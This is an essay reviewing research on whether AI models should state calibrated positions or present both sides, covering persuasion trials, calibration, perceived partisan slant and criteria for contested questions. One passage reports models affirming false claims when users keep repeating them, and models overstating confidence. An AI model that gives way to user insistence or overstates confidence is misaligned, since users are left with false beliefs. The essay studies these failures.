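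A single answer can also change people's opinions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) had an AI give answers on matters of opinion that matched participants' views exactly half of the time. After participants read the answers, agreement rose to 65.2%. If nobody moved away from the AI's view, about three in ten of those who had disagreed with it adopted it. That is a large change for questions on which the AI had no better claim to be right than they did.

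### Trials that compared balanced and opinionated AI

Few researchers have varied the stance an AI takes. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did so with 83 adult students, who discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot gave one argument for and one against whatever the student had said, another always disagreed, and a third always agreed.

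| Chatbot | Students | Changed their stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% |
| Always disagreed | 27 | 59% |
| Always agreed | 27 | 33% |

The difference between the balanced and disagreeing chatbots was statistically significant. The difference between the disagreeing and agreeing ones fell just short.

A third of the students changed their answer after talking with a chatbot that only agreed with them. This suggests that many had no firm opinion and would have answered differently on another occasion anyway, although the study had no group without a chatbot to confirm it. The balanced chatbot produced about the same rate, so it may not have changed anyone's mind. The changed answers also include moves from a definite opinion to "not sure", the outcome that critics of both-sides answers worry about, and Song and colleagues don't count these moves separately.

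The disagreeing chatbot opposed every student, whereas an assistant with a fixed view would agree with some users and disagree with others. If students were evenly divided on the topic, the figures above imply that about 46% would change their answer after using such an assistant, with most of the extra movement towards its view. The study is small and used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so it's better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. When students later debated the topic with a person, those who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their replies, compared with 39% after the balanced one and 31% after the disagreeing one.

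In a much larger study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to 20 value questions on issues such as abortion and gun control. Some were the ordinary answers of five leading models. GPT 5.4 wrote the others, either to argue for one side or to give each side a short paragraph and end by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On each issue, participants stated their own position and then rated one answer without knowing how it had been produced.

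Stray and colleagues first look for answers where no alternative would raise approval in one camp without lowering it in the other. Among these, they call the answer with the smallest approval gap between the camps neutral. The balanced answer met this definition most often. The two camps' approval of it differed by less than 5% on average, and people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side.

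This is the strongest evidence for both-sides answers on value questions. People who disagree about abortion can evidently accept the same reply, and few of them insist on hearing only their own side. But Stray and colleagues deliberately left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing, and they measured approval rather than what readers learned or decided. On a settled question, both sides might well approve equally of an answer that misinforms them.

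Neither trial tested an answer that withholds the assistant's opinion but reports how much support each view has. This option looks the most promising for many questions.

### Whether the model's confidence can be trusted

An advisor that takes positions needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. To test a model's estimates, researchers give it many questions with known answers and have it include a confidence level with each reply. They then group the replies by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct replies. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of replies in each group.

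Suppose a model gives 300 replies at 70% confidence, of which 210 are correct, and 100 at 95%, of which 80 are correct. The gap is zero in the larger group and 15 points in the smaller one, so the expected calibration error is 3.75 points. This low average conceals serious overconfidence in the replies that users are most likely to act on. An average over all subjects can hide a weak subject in the same way, so a developer who wants an assistant to take positions on nutrition needs to know its record on that subject.

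OpenAI's tests of older models gave mixed results. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before the training that turned it into an assistant, but matched it less closely afterwards. In SimpleQA, a 2024 test of short factual questions, models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it, so a user who took the percentages literally would have been misled.

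More recent results concern a simpler skill, admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counts how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said it didn't know. It published the figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column of the table shows what these figures mean for users if each model can correctly answer 60 of every 100 questions.

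| Model | Guesses when it can't answer correctly | Share of its answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 97% |

The model in the first row answers 60 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24, so about 71% of its answers are right. If it presented them all with 95% confidence, its users would do slightly worse than if they had stayed at 50/50, because at that confidence 72.5% of the answers must be right to break even. Users of either Gemini model would do far better.

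Guessing causes fewer errors when the questions are easier. A model that guesses just as freely but knows the answers to 90 of every 100 questions would be right in 94% of its answers. Well-studied, settled questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, are presumably this easy, so even a model that guesses a lot can safely take a position on them. The danger is in obscure questions, where the user is also least able to notice a mistake. Guess rates also don't fully measure calibration, since a model that guessed and added "I'm only 30% sure" might be perfectly calibrated and still count as guessing.

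Some evidence suggests that models can identify which of their claims are doubtful. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue accurately for conspiracy theories, the average rating of its claims rose from 67.5 to 85.6 out of 100. The model couldn't have improved without some ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. The standard model already had this ability but wasn't instructed to use it.

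An AI's confidence should also stay the same when only the user's insistence has changed. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it. Calibration tests with only one prompt per question would miss this behavior.

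Users don't reliably catch an AI's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People follow wrong advice partly because they overlook signs of error and partly because they assume the system is more reliable than their own judgment.

### Where the errors lean

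Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai report that this held across countries and models, even though the models had instructions to stick to the facts. They suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the information the models have learned.

These models were arguing a case they had been assigned, so the result doesn't show that a model giving its honest view would make more errors in favour of the left. Their training data may have contained fewer accurate arguments for right-leaning candidates, or they may have copied the claims that those candidates' supporters make online. The result does mean that a both-sides answer could contain a weaker and less accurate case for the right, which would be unfair to conservatives and mislead everyone else.

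Danish researchers tested political advice against something closer to a known answer. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to an election questionnaire and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. A chatbot should usually tell a voter with a Conservative candidate's opinions to vote Conservative. But some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance far too often. Because these three parties span the political spectrum, a test that only compared left with right could have missed the pattern.

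### One model and millions of users

Human advisors also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. Suppose a million patients each ask their own doctor about a drug, and each doctor has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 50,000 patients will get bad advice. If they instead all ask one AI model that gives everyone the same answer and has the same 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all million do. The expected number of patients who get bad advice is the same in both cases, but only the model has a realistic chance of misleading all of them.

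In a vote, shared errors also make the group less likely to be right. If 101 people decide a factual question by majority, and each follows a different advisor who is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time as long as the advisors err independently, because most of them are rarely wrong at once. If everyone follows the same AI model, with the same 60% accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Condorcet proved a general version of the result for independent errors in the eighteenth century.

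A model's error can decide an election even if most voters don't follow the model. In a large electorate where all other voters have independent advisors who are right 60% of the time, the error decides the result once more than a sixth of voters follow the model, because the rest then cast less than half of all votes for the correct answer. If the other advisors are right only 55% of the time, a tenth of voters is enough. In AP-NORC's poll, 10% of American adults had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. They don't all use the same model, and many will ignore their model's recommendation, so the electorate is further from these thresholds than the poll suggests.

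This argument for reticence is serious, but it has limits. Human judgments aren't independent in practice, because doctors read the same guidelines and voters watch the same television channels. A developer can correct a model's mistake for all of its users at once, whereas a mistaken belief among doctors can take years to disappear. Errors in a both-sides answer are also just as correlated as errors in a verdict, because everyone who asks gets the same omissions.

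The objection that one AI can influence many people is stronger on value questions, where nobody can show that the AI's view is right and a society may reasonably want its members to reach different conclusions. In a two-candidate race, if 10 per cent of voters asked an AI for advice and one in 25 of them switched to the candidate it favoured, the margin would change by 0.8 percentage points.

### How a both-sides answer steers

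An assistant that withholds a verdict still influences readers, because someone has to decide which sides to include. An answer on the minimum wage might set "raise it" against "keep it where it is", or "keep it where it is" against "abolish it". Both answers are balanced, but a reader who ends up halfway between the two views will favour a modest rise in the first case and a cut in the second. The assistant can also influence the reader's conclusion through the order of the arguments and its choice of the strongest one.

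*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people read AI summaries of historical events. The summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions, but they still shifted readers' social and political opinions.

An AI can also take the middle as its position and persuade people towards it. In a study published by ZEW, a German economic research institute, researchers instructed a chatbot to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale on American support for Ukraine, using fact-checked arguments suited to each person's starting view. Among 811 Americans, this chatbot substantially reduced polarisation compared with one that discussed the subject neutrally. An assistant can therefore discuss both sides without pulling everyone to the centre, but a developer who rewarded it for sounding moderate might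 unintentionally produce that effect.

A calibrated position shows users which way an answer leans, so they can argue with it. An assistant's choice of which sides to present is much harder to notice, because users can't tell that a view is missing if they have never heard of it. A developer could measure the effect of this choice by randomly assigning users to see different pairs of sides on the same question, then comparing their opinions. If the opinions differed, the assistant would be steering people even though none of its answers took a position.

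## Which answers users trust

Users can't easily tell which views an assistant has left out, but they do judge whether its answers lean left or right. This perceived slant may differ from other measures of bias. Developers have a practical reason to care about it, because people may stop consulting an assistant that seems to favour their opponents.

### How Americans rated 24 models

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. They asked 10,007 Americans to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and collected 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Most of the questions concerned policy. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, quotes two of them: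 whether the United States should impose additional tariffs, and whether to raise the federal minimum wage significantly.

Participants compared two answers at a time. According to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of any bias. The researchers averaged these judgements into a score for each model, with negative numbers indicating a lean towards the Democrats.

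OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Participants saw a Democratic lean in its answers on 27 topics and no lean on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with no lean on 21 topics, a Democratic lean on six and a Republican lean on three. Suppose each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic lean, +1 for a Republican lean and 0 for neither. A model would then score −0.17 if 30% of judgements were Democratic, 13% Republican and 57% neither. A model's average rating can therefore lean left on nearly every topic even though most readers see no lean.

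*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Democrats also saw a left lean in the models of seven of the eight companies, while Republicans saw a stronger one in all eight. The ratings are therefore unlikely to reflect only conservative suspicion of technology companies. Elon Musk has often attacked "woke" AI, yet his company xAI's models were rated the second most left-leaning. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok was rated furthest left, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*.

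Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to be neutral. The resulting answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". On the death penalty, an ordinary answer from Alibaba's model Qwen recommended abolition because execution rules out a second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers thought it leaned left. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for each side and noted that the states remain divided.

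Participants saw less slant in the neutral answers and rated their quality higher. They were also more likely to trust these answers and to consider using the model that wrote them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, whose interest in using the models rose modestly.

The neutral instruction both removed the verdict and added the opposing case, so the experiment can't show which change won people's trust. Readers of Qwen's answer may have objected to its conclusion or to its omission of every reason for keeping the death penalty. If the omission was the problem, an assistant could present the opposing case and still take a position.

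Hall adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that participants had judged unslanted. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the neutral instruction, since participants may have seen no slant in an answer because they liked it.

### What a rating of fairness leaves out

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people on each side of an issue rated four kinds of answer from GPT 5.4. The table shows their average approval across the 20 value questions, on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

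| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues for the reader's side | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Argues for the other side | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than ordinary ones among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. This fits the earlier finding that a neutral instruction matters most to Republicans. Some losses on individual issues were much larger. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, and on cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there are "not two sides of this coin".

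Participants also rated how fair each answer was. On average, they rated answers that argued only for their own side about as fair as balanced ones, scoring them at most 2% higher.

Asking readers to rate an answer's accuracy wouldn't show whether they learned the truth. In news research that Stray and colleagues cite, people's ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty rose and fell together, as if they all measured one general opinion of the source. To find out whether readers learned the truth, a developer has to test what they believe afterwards.

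Neither study could have done this, because both used questions with no agreed answer. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be correct. He and his colleagues plan to test questions with clear factual answers, and he suspects that people may see bias in an assistant that only tells them the facts.

Neutrality can also make users trust a company less. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that the answer was up to each individual. Google quickly fixed this after widespread ridicule. Hall uses the case to argue that an assistant should give a verdict when the evidence is overwhelming.

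Surveys of this size are expensive, so developers have an incentive to use AI models in place of human readers. Hall found that models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports that human readers saw less bias in news that AI had rewritten to remove it, but that every model simulating those readers overestimated the improvement. A company that relied on simulated readers could easily believe it had removed bias that its users still noticed.

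### Raising an objection and answering it

Users trust neutral answers partly because they don't take a side. Older research on persuasion suggests that an advisor might be able to take a side and still gain credibility, depending on how it handles the opposing argument.

Psychologists call a message two-sided if it argues for a conclusion and also mentions the case against it. Suppose an assistant tells a parent that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. If it gives only the evidence for that, the message is one-sided. To make the message two-sided, the assistant might add that parents often notice the signs of autism soon after the vaccination, which makes the two seem connected. It could leave that point unanswered or explain that the signs tend to appear at that age in unvaccinated children too.

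Allen's (1991) *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found that messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they raised and refuted the opposing case, but less persuasive if they raised it and left it unanswered. An earlier experiment with 17 different messages, *Testing a model of message sidedness*, produced the same ranking.

O'Keefe (1999) pooled far more evidence, 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. He also analyzed advertising separately from other subjects. The table compares each kind of two-sided message with a one-sided one.

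| Subject | Opposing case | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not advertising | Answered | Higher | Higher |
| Not advertising | Left unanswered | No difference | Lower |
| Advertising | Answered | No difference (few studies) | No difference (few studies) |
| Advertising | Left unanswered | Higher | No difference |

Outside advertising, a speaker who mentions an objection without answering it doesn't seem more honest than one who leaves it out. An assistant that adds "but some people disagree" to a firm answer may therefore weaken its message without seeming more honest.

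One explanation is that people expect persuaders to hide inconvenient facts and therefore discount what they hear. Someone who raises the best objection unprompted and answers it gives them less reason to discount the message. Allen also tested a rival theory that the best kind of message depends on how favourable the audience already is. The data didn't support it, and O'Keefe likewise found that people's initial position and education made little difference. This makes the findings easier for an AI advisor to apply, since it often doesn't know a user's initial position or education.

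This research supports giving a calibrated position that includes the strongest opposing argument and a direct reply to it. On an open question, though, an honest advisor may have no adequate reply. For example, an assistant that thinks a modest rise in the minimum wage will probably eliminate few jobs has to admit that some good studies find losses among teenagers. That admission may make the assistant less persuasive, which is appropriate because an advisor's job is to leave people with the right amount of confidence, and here the user should be less certain.

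The findings apply less directly to both-sides answers, which don't argue for a position, because every message in these studies did, even those that left the objection unanswered. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, including whether to use a one-sided or two-sided message. They concluded that the average differences are small and that persuaders can't count on them in any given case.

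No experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with AI-written answers. Researchers could easily give people the same verdict on the same question with no objection, an unanswered objection or an answered one, then measure how much they trust the assistant and how accurate their beliefs are. Adding a group that read a both-sides answer would show whether people trust neutral answers because they omit a verdict or because they acknowledge the opposing case.

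### How readers interpret stated confidence

A calibrated position also depends on readers understanding how confident the assistant is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using 301 Americans and three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answers and explanations for 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

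They then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but the confidence of people reading their explanations scored only 59% or 60%. Most of the useful information in the models about which answers were doubtful therefore did not reach readers.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the overestimate would probably be smaller on everyday questions.

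In a second experiment, people read answers in which the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their confidence in the answers clearly rose with the model's stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read a single sentence. This is a hazard for any assistant that explains its doubts at length, since the extra text may make it more convincing.

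Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording of answers regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if the wording reflected that confidence, they looked only at the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, readers were much better at judging which answers to believe. But this was a simulation from existing data, and nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

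Better judgement didn't make people's exam answers more accurate either. Participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a better source to consult, such as a doctor or a reliable website, and the participants had only their own knowledge.

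The limit on what honest wording can achieve still applies to more recent models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the typical figure for separating right from wrong answers at 70% to 85% across many methods and tasks. In its example, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

### The words for uncertainty

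Small changes in wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how many people did so when the answer began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| It's most likely | 84% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
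| I am certain it's | 96% |

The figures are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Still, people relied on "most likely" almost as often as on "I'm sure", although the phrase explicitly leaves room for error. People can rely on an answer without being certain of it, since someone who has to act may reasonably go with a 70% chance. But if an assistant uses "most likely" for answers with a 60% chance of being right, most people will probably act on them.

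Phrases that express probability have fairly stable meanings when averaged over many readers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a 2022 meta-analysis of the probabilities people attach to 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to choose phrases that match a model's confidence. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that individual readers vary a great deal around those averages, and it finds that most models choose their hedges badly unless someone prompts or trains them to do better. Research reviewed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that a model's expressions of doubt don't reliably follow its internal confidence.

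How much a misreading matters depends on how likely the claim is to be true. If a claim has a 60% chance of being true, readers get a better Brier score than they would by assuming 50/50 only if they take the assistant to mean something between 50% and 70%. If the chance is 75% or more, any reading above 50% improves their score.

Vague wording is fairly safe on settled questions, because even a reader who takes "almost certainly" to mean 80% learns a lot. On open questions, it can easily do more harm than good. An assistant could reduce the risk by adding a number, as in "probably (about 60%)". The number would remove the ambiguity, but it would still mislead people if the estimate was wrong.

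### Whether a distrusted advisor can still inform

The main practical argument for neutrality is that an advisor can't inform people who distrust it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison came close to testing this. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. ChatGPT, instructed not to make up evidence, then tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold.

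Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw him photographed with a politician from that party. Both messages used only true information. Because Altman has given money to Democrats and to Donald Trump's inauguration, the researchers could make him look like an opponent to participants from either party.

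Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read no message, and by 0.86 points among those who got the stronger warning, a 28% smaller drop (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share who abandoned the misconception altogether was 34.4% in the first group and 22.1% in the second. A general warning that AI systems may be biased, without naming a direction, had no detectable effect, which suggests that participants minded a partisan advisor much more than an imperfect one.

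Distrust weakened the advisor's effect considerably, but more than two-thirds of it remained. If half of all users distrusted an assistant this much, the average correction would be 1.03 points, or 86% of the correction if everyone trusted it. If that half stopped using it, the average would be 0.60 points. A both-sides answer that everyone trusted would have to correct misconceptions by more than 0.60 points to beat even that outcome, and the experiment didn't test whether one could.

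Lasting distrust may do more damage than an on-screen warning. Around a fifth of participants couldn't correctly recall whether they had read about a bias and which one, so the warning probably had a larger effect on people who really believed it. DiGiuseppe and Robison also paid people to finish the conversation, whereas a suspicious user at home can close the window. Those who got the stronger warning were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, but the ones who did take part wrote more than the others and argued back.

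Neutral answers also can't remove every cause of distrust. Conservatives complain about the slant of the answers, but Brookings notes that liberals worry about technology executives' closeness to the Trump administration. A neutral answer about the minimum wage won't reassure someone who objects to the company's politics. Other facts about a model's origin may matter less. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model's influence didn't depend on which country people thought it came from.

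Brookings also warns that chatbots could split along party lines, with each camp using its own. Stray and colleagues think one source that everyone trusts is better than several that are each trusted by only one side. That gives developers a good reason to have assistants withhold opinions on abortion or the death penalty. An assistant that keeps its opinion on abortion to itself withholds no checkable facts. If staying silent keeps the trust of a parent who later asks about the measles vaccine, that is an important benefit to the parent.

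This argument depends on trust carrying over from one subject to another, which nobody seems to have tested. Researchers could randomly assign users to an assistant that takes their side on abortion, takes the opposite side or presents both, and then have it correct a false belief about vaccines. If the correction worked equally well in all three groups, developers would have much less reason to fear that an assistant's opinion on one subject will reduce users' trust in it on another.

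## Which questions should get two sides, and who decides

A developer that wants its assistant to withhold its opinion on abortion but speak plainly about measles needs a rule for telling these questions apart. Teachers faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Philosophers of education call teaching "directive" when the teacher tries to persuade students of an answer, and "non-directive" when the teacher presents a question without trying to settle it for them.

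Four sorting rules have serious support. This is roughly what each implies for the three example questions.

| Rule | Do vaccines cause autism? | Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Should abortion be legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epistemic criterion:** give two sides if reasonable people can hold either view | Verdict | Two sides | Two sides, if both have defensible arguments |
| **Public controversy:** give two sides if many people disagree | Two sides | Two sides | Two sides |
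| **Expert consensus:** give two sides if the relevant experts disagree | Verdict | Two sides | Unclear who the experts are |
| **Maximum equal approval:** give the answer that rival camps approve of equally, and as highly as possible | Possibly two sides | Two sides | Two sides |

### What reasonable people can dispute

The philosopher Michael Hand defends the epistemic criterion, which he took from Robert Dearden. Under this criterion, a question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without either view being contrary to reason. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since some people believe the earth is flat.

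Hand treats some moral questions as settled. In *Should We Teach Homosexuality as a Controversial Issue?* (Hand, 2007), he argues that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible, so the question fails the test. According to Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide to the paper, Hand rejects three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong and concludes that schools should encourage students to see such acts as morally acceptable.

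On abortion, the same method requires someone to examine the arguments about an embryo's moral standing and decide whether each side has a defensible one. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether arguments from scripture count, which *What is a controversial issue?* discusses in response to Hand. Abortion would probably remain an open question even without them, because people also argue about moral standing on secular grounds. But the method doesn't guarantee that result, and a developer who adopted it would have to be willing to announce that one side has no defensible argument.

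Hand's critics doubt that anyone can do this sorting reliably. Cooling (2014), in *The Epistemic Criterion*, accuses him of being too confident that reason is decisive. *Directive teaching in the community of moral inquiry* (2020) warns that arguments we find decisive may look to other people like rationalisations of our own society's standards. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but points out that they may mistake a controversial standard for an uncontroversial one. Hand (2020) rejects the claims that all moral standards are controversial and that sorting them is too demanding, and he defends his criterion again in *Revisited* (2025). But misjudgement is a more serious worry for an AI developer than for a teacher, because a developer's mistake could affect far more people than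 a single class.

Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts a version of the criterion but not Hand's reasons for it. Hand had argued that a teacher who won't endorse a well-supported answer teaches students that evidence doesn't settle anything. Tillson agrees with two other critics, Warnick and Smith, that students may instead conclude that the teacher wants them to work it out for themselves. This objection is weaker for AI advisors, because someone who asks an assistant whether vaccines cause autism hasn't been set an exercise and may well take the lack of an answer to mean that the question is unsettled.

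Hand also argued that a teacher can persuade students of a view that others may reasonably reject only by non-rational means. Tillson points out that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. This is true of most open questions, so an advisor can argue that a view is probably true without indoctrinating anyone. Tillson still wants teachers to hold back on such questions, because they may make students too confident. He writes that it would be absurd to teach that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs in the same way as one teaches that dinosaurs existed. An advisor can avoid this problem by stating how sure it is of each claim, an option that Hand's choice between persuading and not persuading leaves out.

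Tillson's own defence depends on the stakes. He imagines a smoker with lung cancer who asks his doctor why nobody told him that smoking causes it. The doctor replies, "You never asked." Tillson concludes that people who know such things have a duty to volunteer them. He limits the epistemic criterion to beliefs about which being wrong or undecided does serious harm, and the safety of the measles vaccine clearly qualifies. He admits that he is much less sure how the criterion applies outside teaching. Adults who consult an assistant, unlike pupils, can leave whenever they like.

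### What people do dispute, and what experts agree on

Sorting questions by public controversy appeals to a company because it can use an opinion poll instead of judging the evidence. But this rule treats every popular error as an open question, and it lets anyone with a large enough following make a settled question count as open.

An advisor could still use public opinion to decide which claims to address, while using the evidence to decide what to conclude about them. Tillson recommends a similar approach for teachers. He advises them not to ask a class whether vaccines cause autism if no student suspects that they do, because the question itself raises a doubt. If students do believe it, he wants teachers to bring up the claim and correct it.

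The philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes between experts and much of the public from disputes among experts alone, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. The dispute over vaccines and autism is largely between experts and part of the public. An AI advisor that presents both sides without saying who holds each view makes this dispute look like one among experts.

Tillson relies on expert agreement to apply his criterion, since no teacher can weigh the evidence in every field. This requires deciding whom to count as an expert, a problem the philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed in a 2001 paper on how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials and their peers' assessments of them, any interests or biases that might explain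 their views, and how often they have been right before.

Goldman warned that the number of people who hold a view means little if they have copied one another. Suppose a claim starts out at 50/50, and each of ten experts has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. Eight accept it and two reject it. If all ten worked independently, the claim is more than 99% likely to be true. If the eight just repeat one colleague's opinion, they count as one expert against two, and the claim is only 30% likely to be true. Most real cases fall in between. As Tillson notes, climate scientists reached much of their agreement by working together, and researchers who check each other's results do add some evidence.

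This rule correctly classifies the minimum wage as disputed, though economists agree more about small rises than about large ones. It is least useful on abortion. Doctors know the medical risks and philosophers know the arguments, but a vote of either profession wouldn't show whose values should prevail. Agreement within a field may also reflect who joins it. If most theologians believe in God, part of the reason is surely that believers are more likely to study theology.

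### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes letting the opposing sides judge whether an answer is neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines a neutral answer as one that equal shares of each side consider fair to their view, with those shares as large as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

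In Stray and colleagues' experiment, this meant discarding any answer if another would raise approval on one side without lowering it on the other, then choosing the remaining answer with the smallest approval gap. Without the first step, an outright refusal that everyone hated equally could be chosen because it would have no gap.

The method doesn't need a single left-right scale, and outsiders can check the result with a survey. The method works well on questions of value. On each of the 20 issues in the experiment, including abortion, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other kind won on more than 15%.

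Factual questions are a different matter. These invented scores show what could happen with vaccines and autism.

| Answer | People who reject a link | People who believe in one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No", with the evidence | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| "No", with the evidence and an explanation of why parents suspect a link | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Both sides at equal length, no verdict | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
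| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Here the two groups don't agree that any answer is better than another, so all four pass the first step, and the rule then picks the both-sides answer. The size of each group makes no difference. Stray and colleagues present this as a protection for minorities, and on questions of value it is. But on a settled question, it gives the people who are wrong as much influence over the answer as everyone else.

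Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an answer people approve of isn't necessarily true. They expect people to object to misleading arguments, which should make the winning answer more accurate. In the table, though, approval of the both-sides answer among those who reject a link would have to drop from 0.55 to below 0.30 for the second answer to win. People are also poor at noticing when an AI is misleading them, as Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories showed. Stray's June 2025 research proposal, *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), included factual questions with a known answer, but the published experiment left them out, so their expectation remains untested.

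Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from voting theory. If an answer has room for *k* sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population gets one. A like-minded fifth of the public would be guaranteed a place in an answer with five sides but not in one with two, so whoever chooses *k* can decide whether a view appears. The rule also ignores how plausible a view is, so it has the same weakness as sorting questions by public controversy.

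A developer could keep the method and avoid its worst result by first discarding every answer that misstates the weight of the evidence. The developer could then use equal approval to choose the most acceptable of the accurate answers. In the table, only the two versions of "no" would remain, and the one that explains why parents suspect a link would be chosen.

### Separating the facts from the values

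Most political questions mix facts with values, so an advisor often doesn't have to choose between giving a verdict and presenting two sides. It can give a verdict on the factual part, say how confident it is, and then explain which values favour which conclusion.

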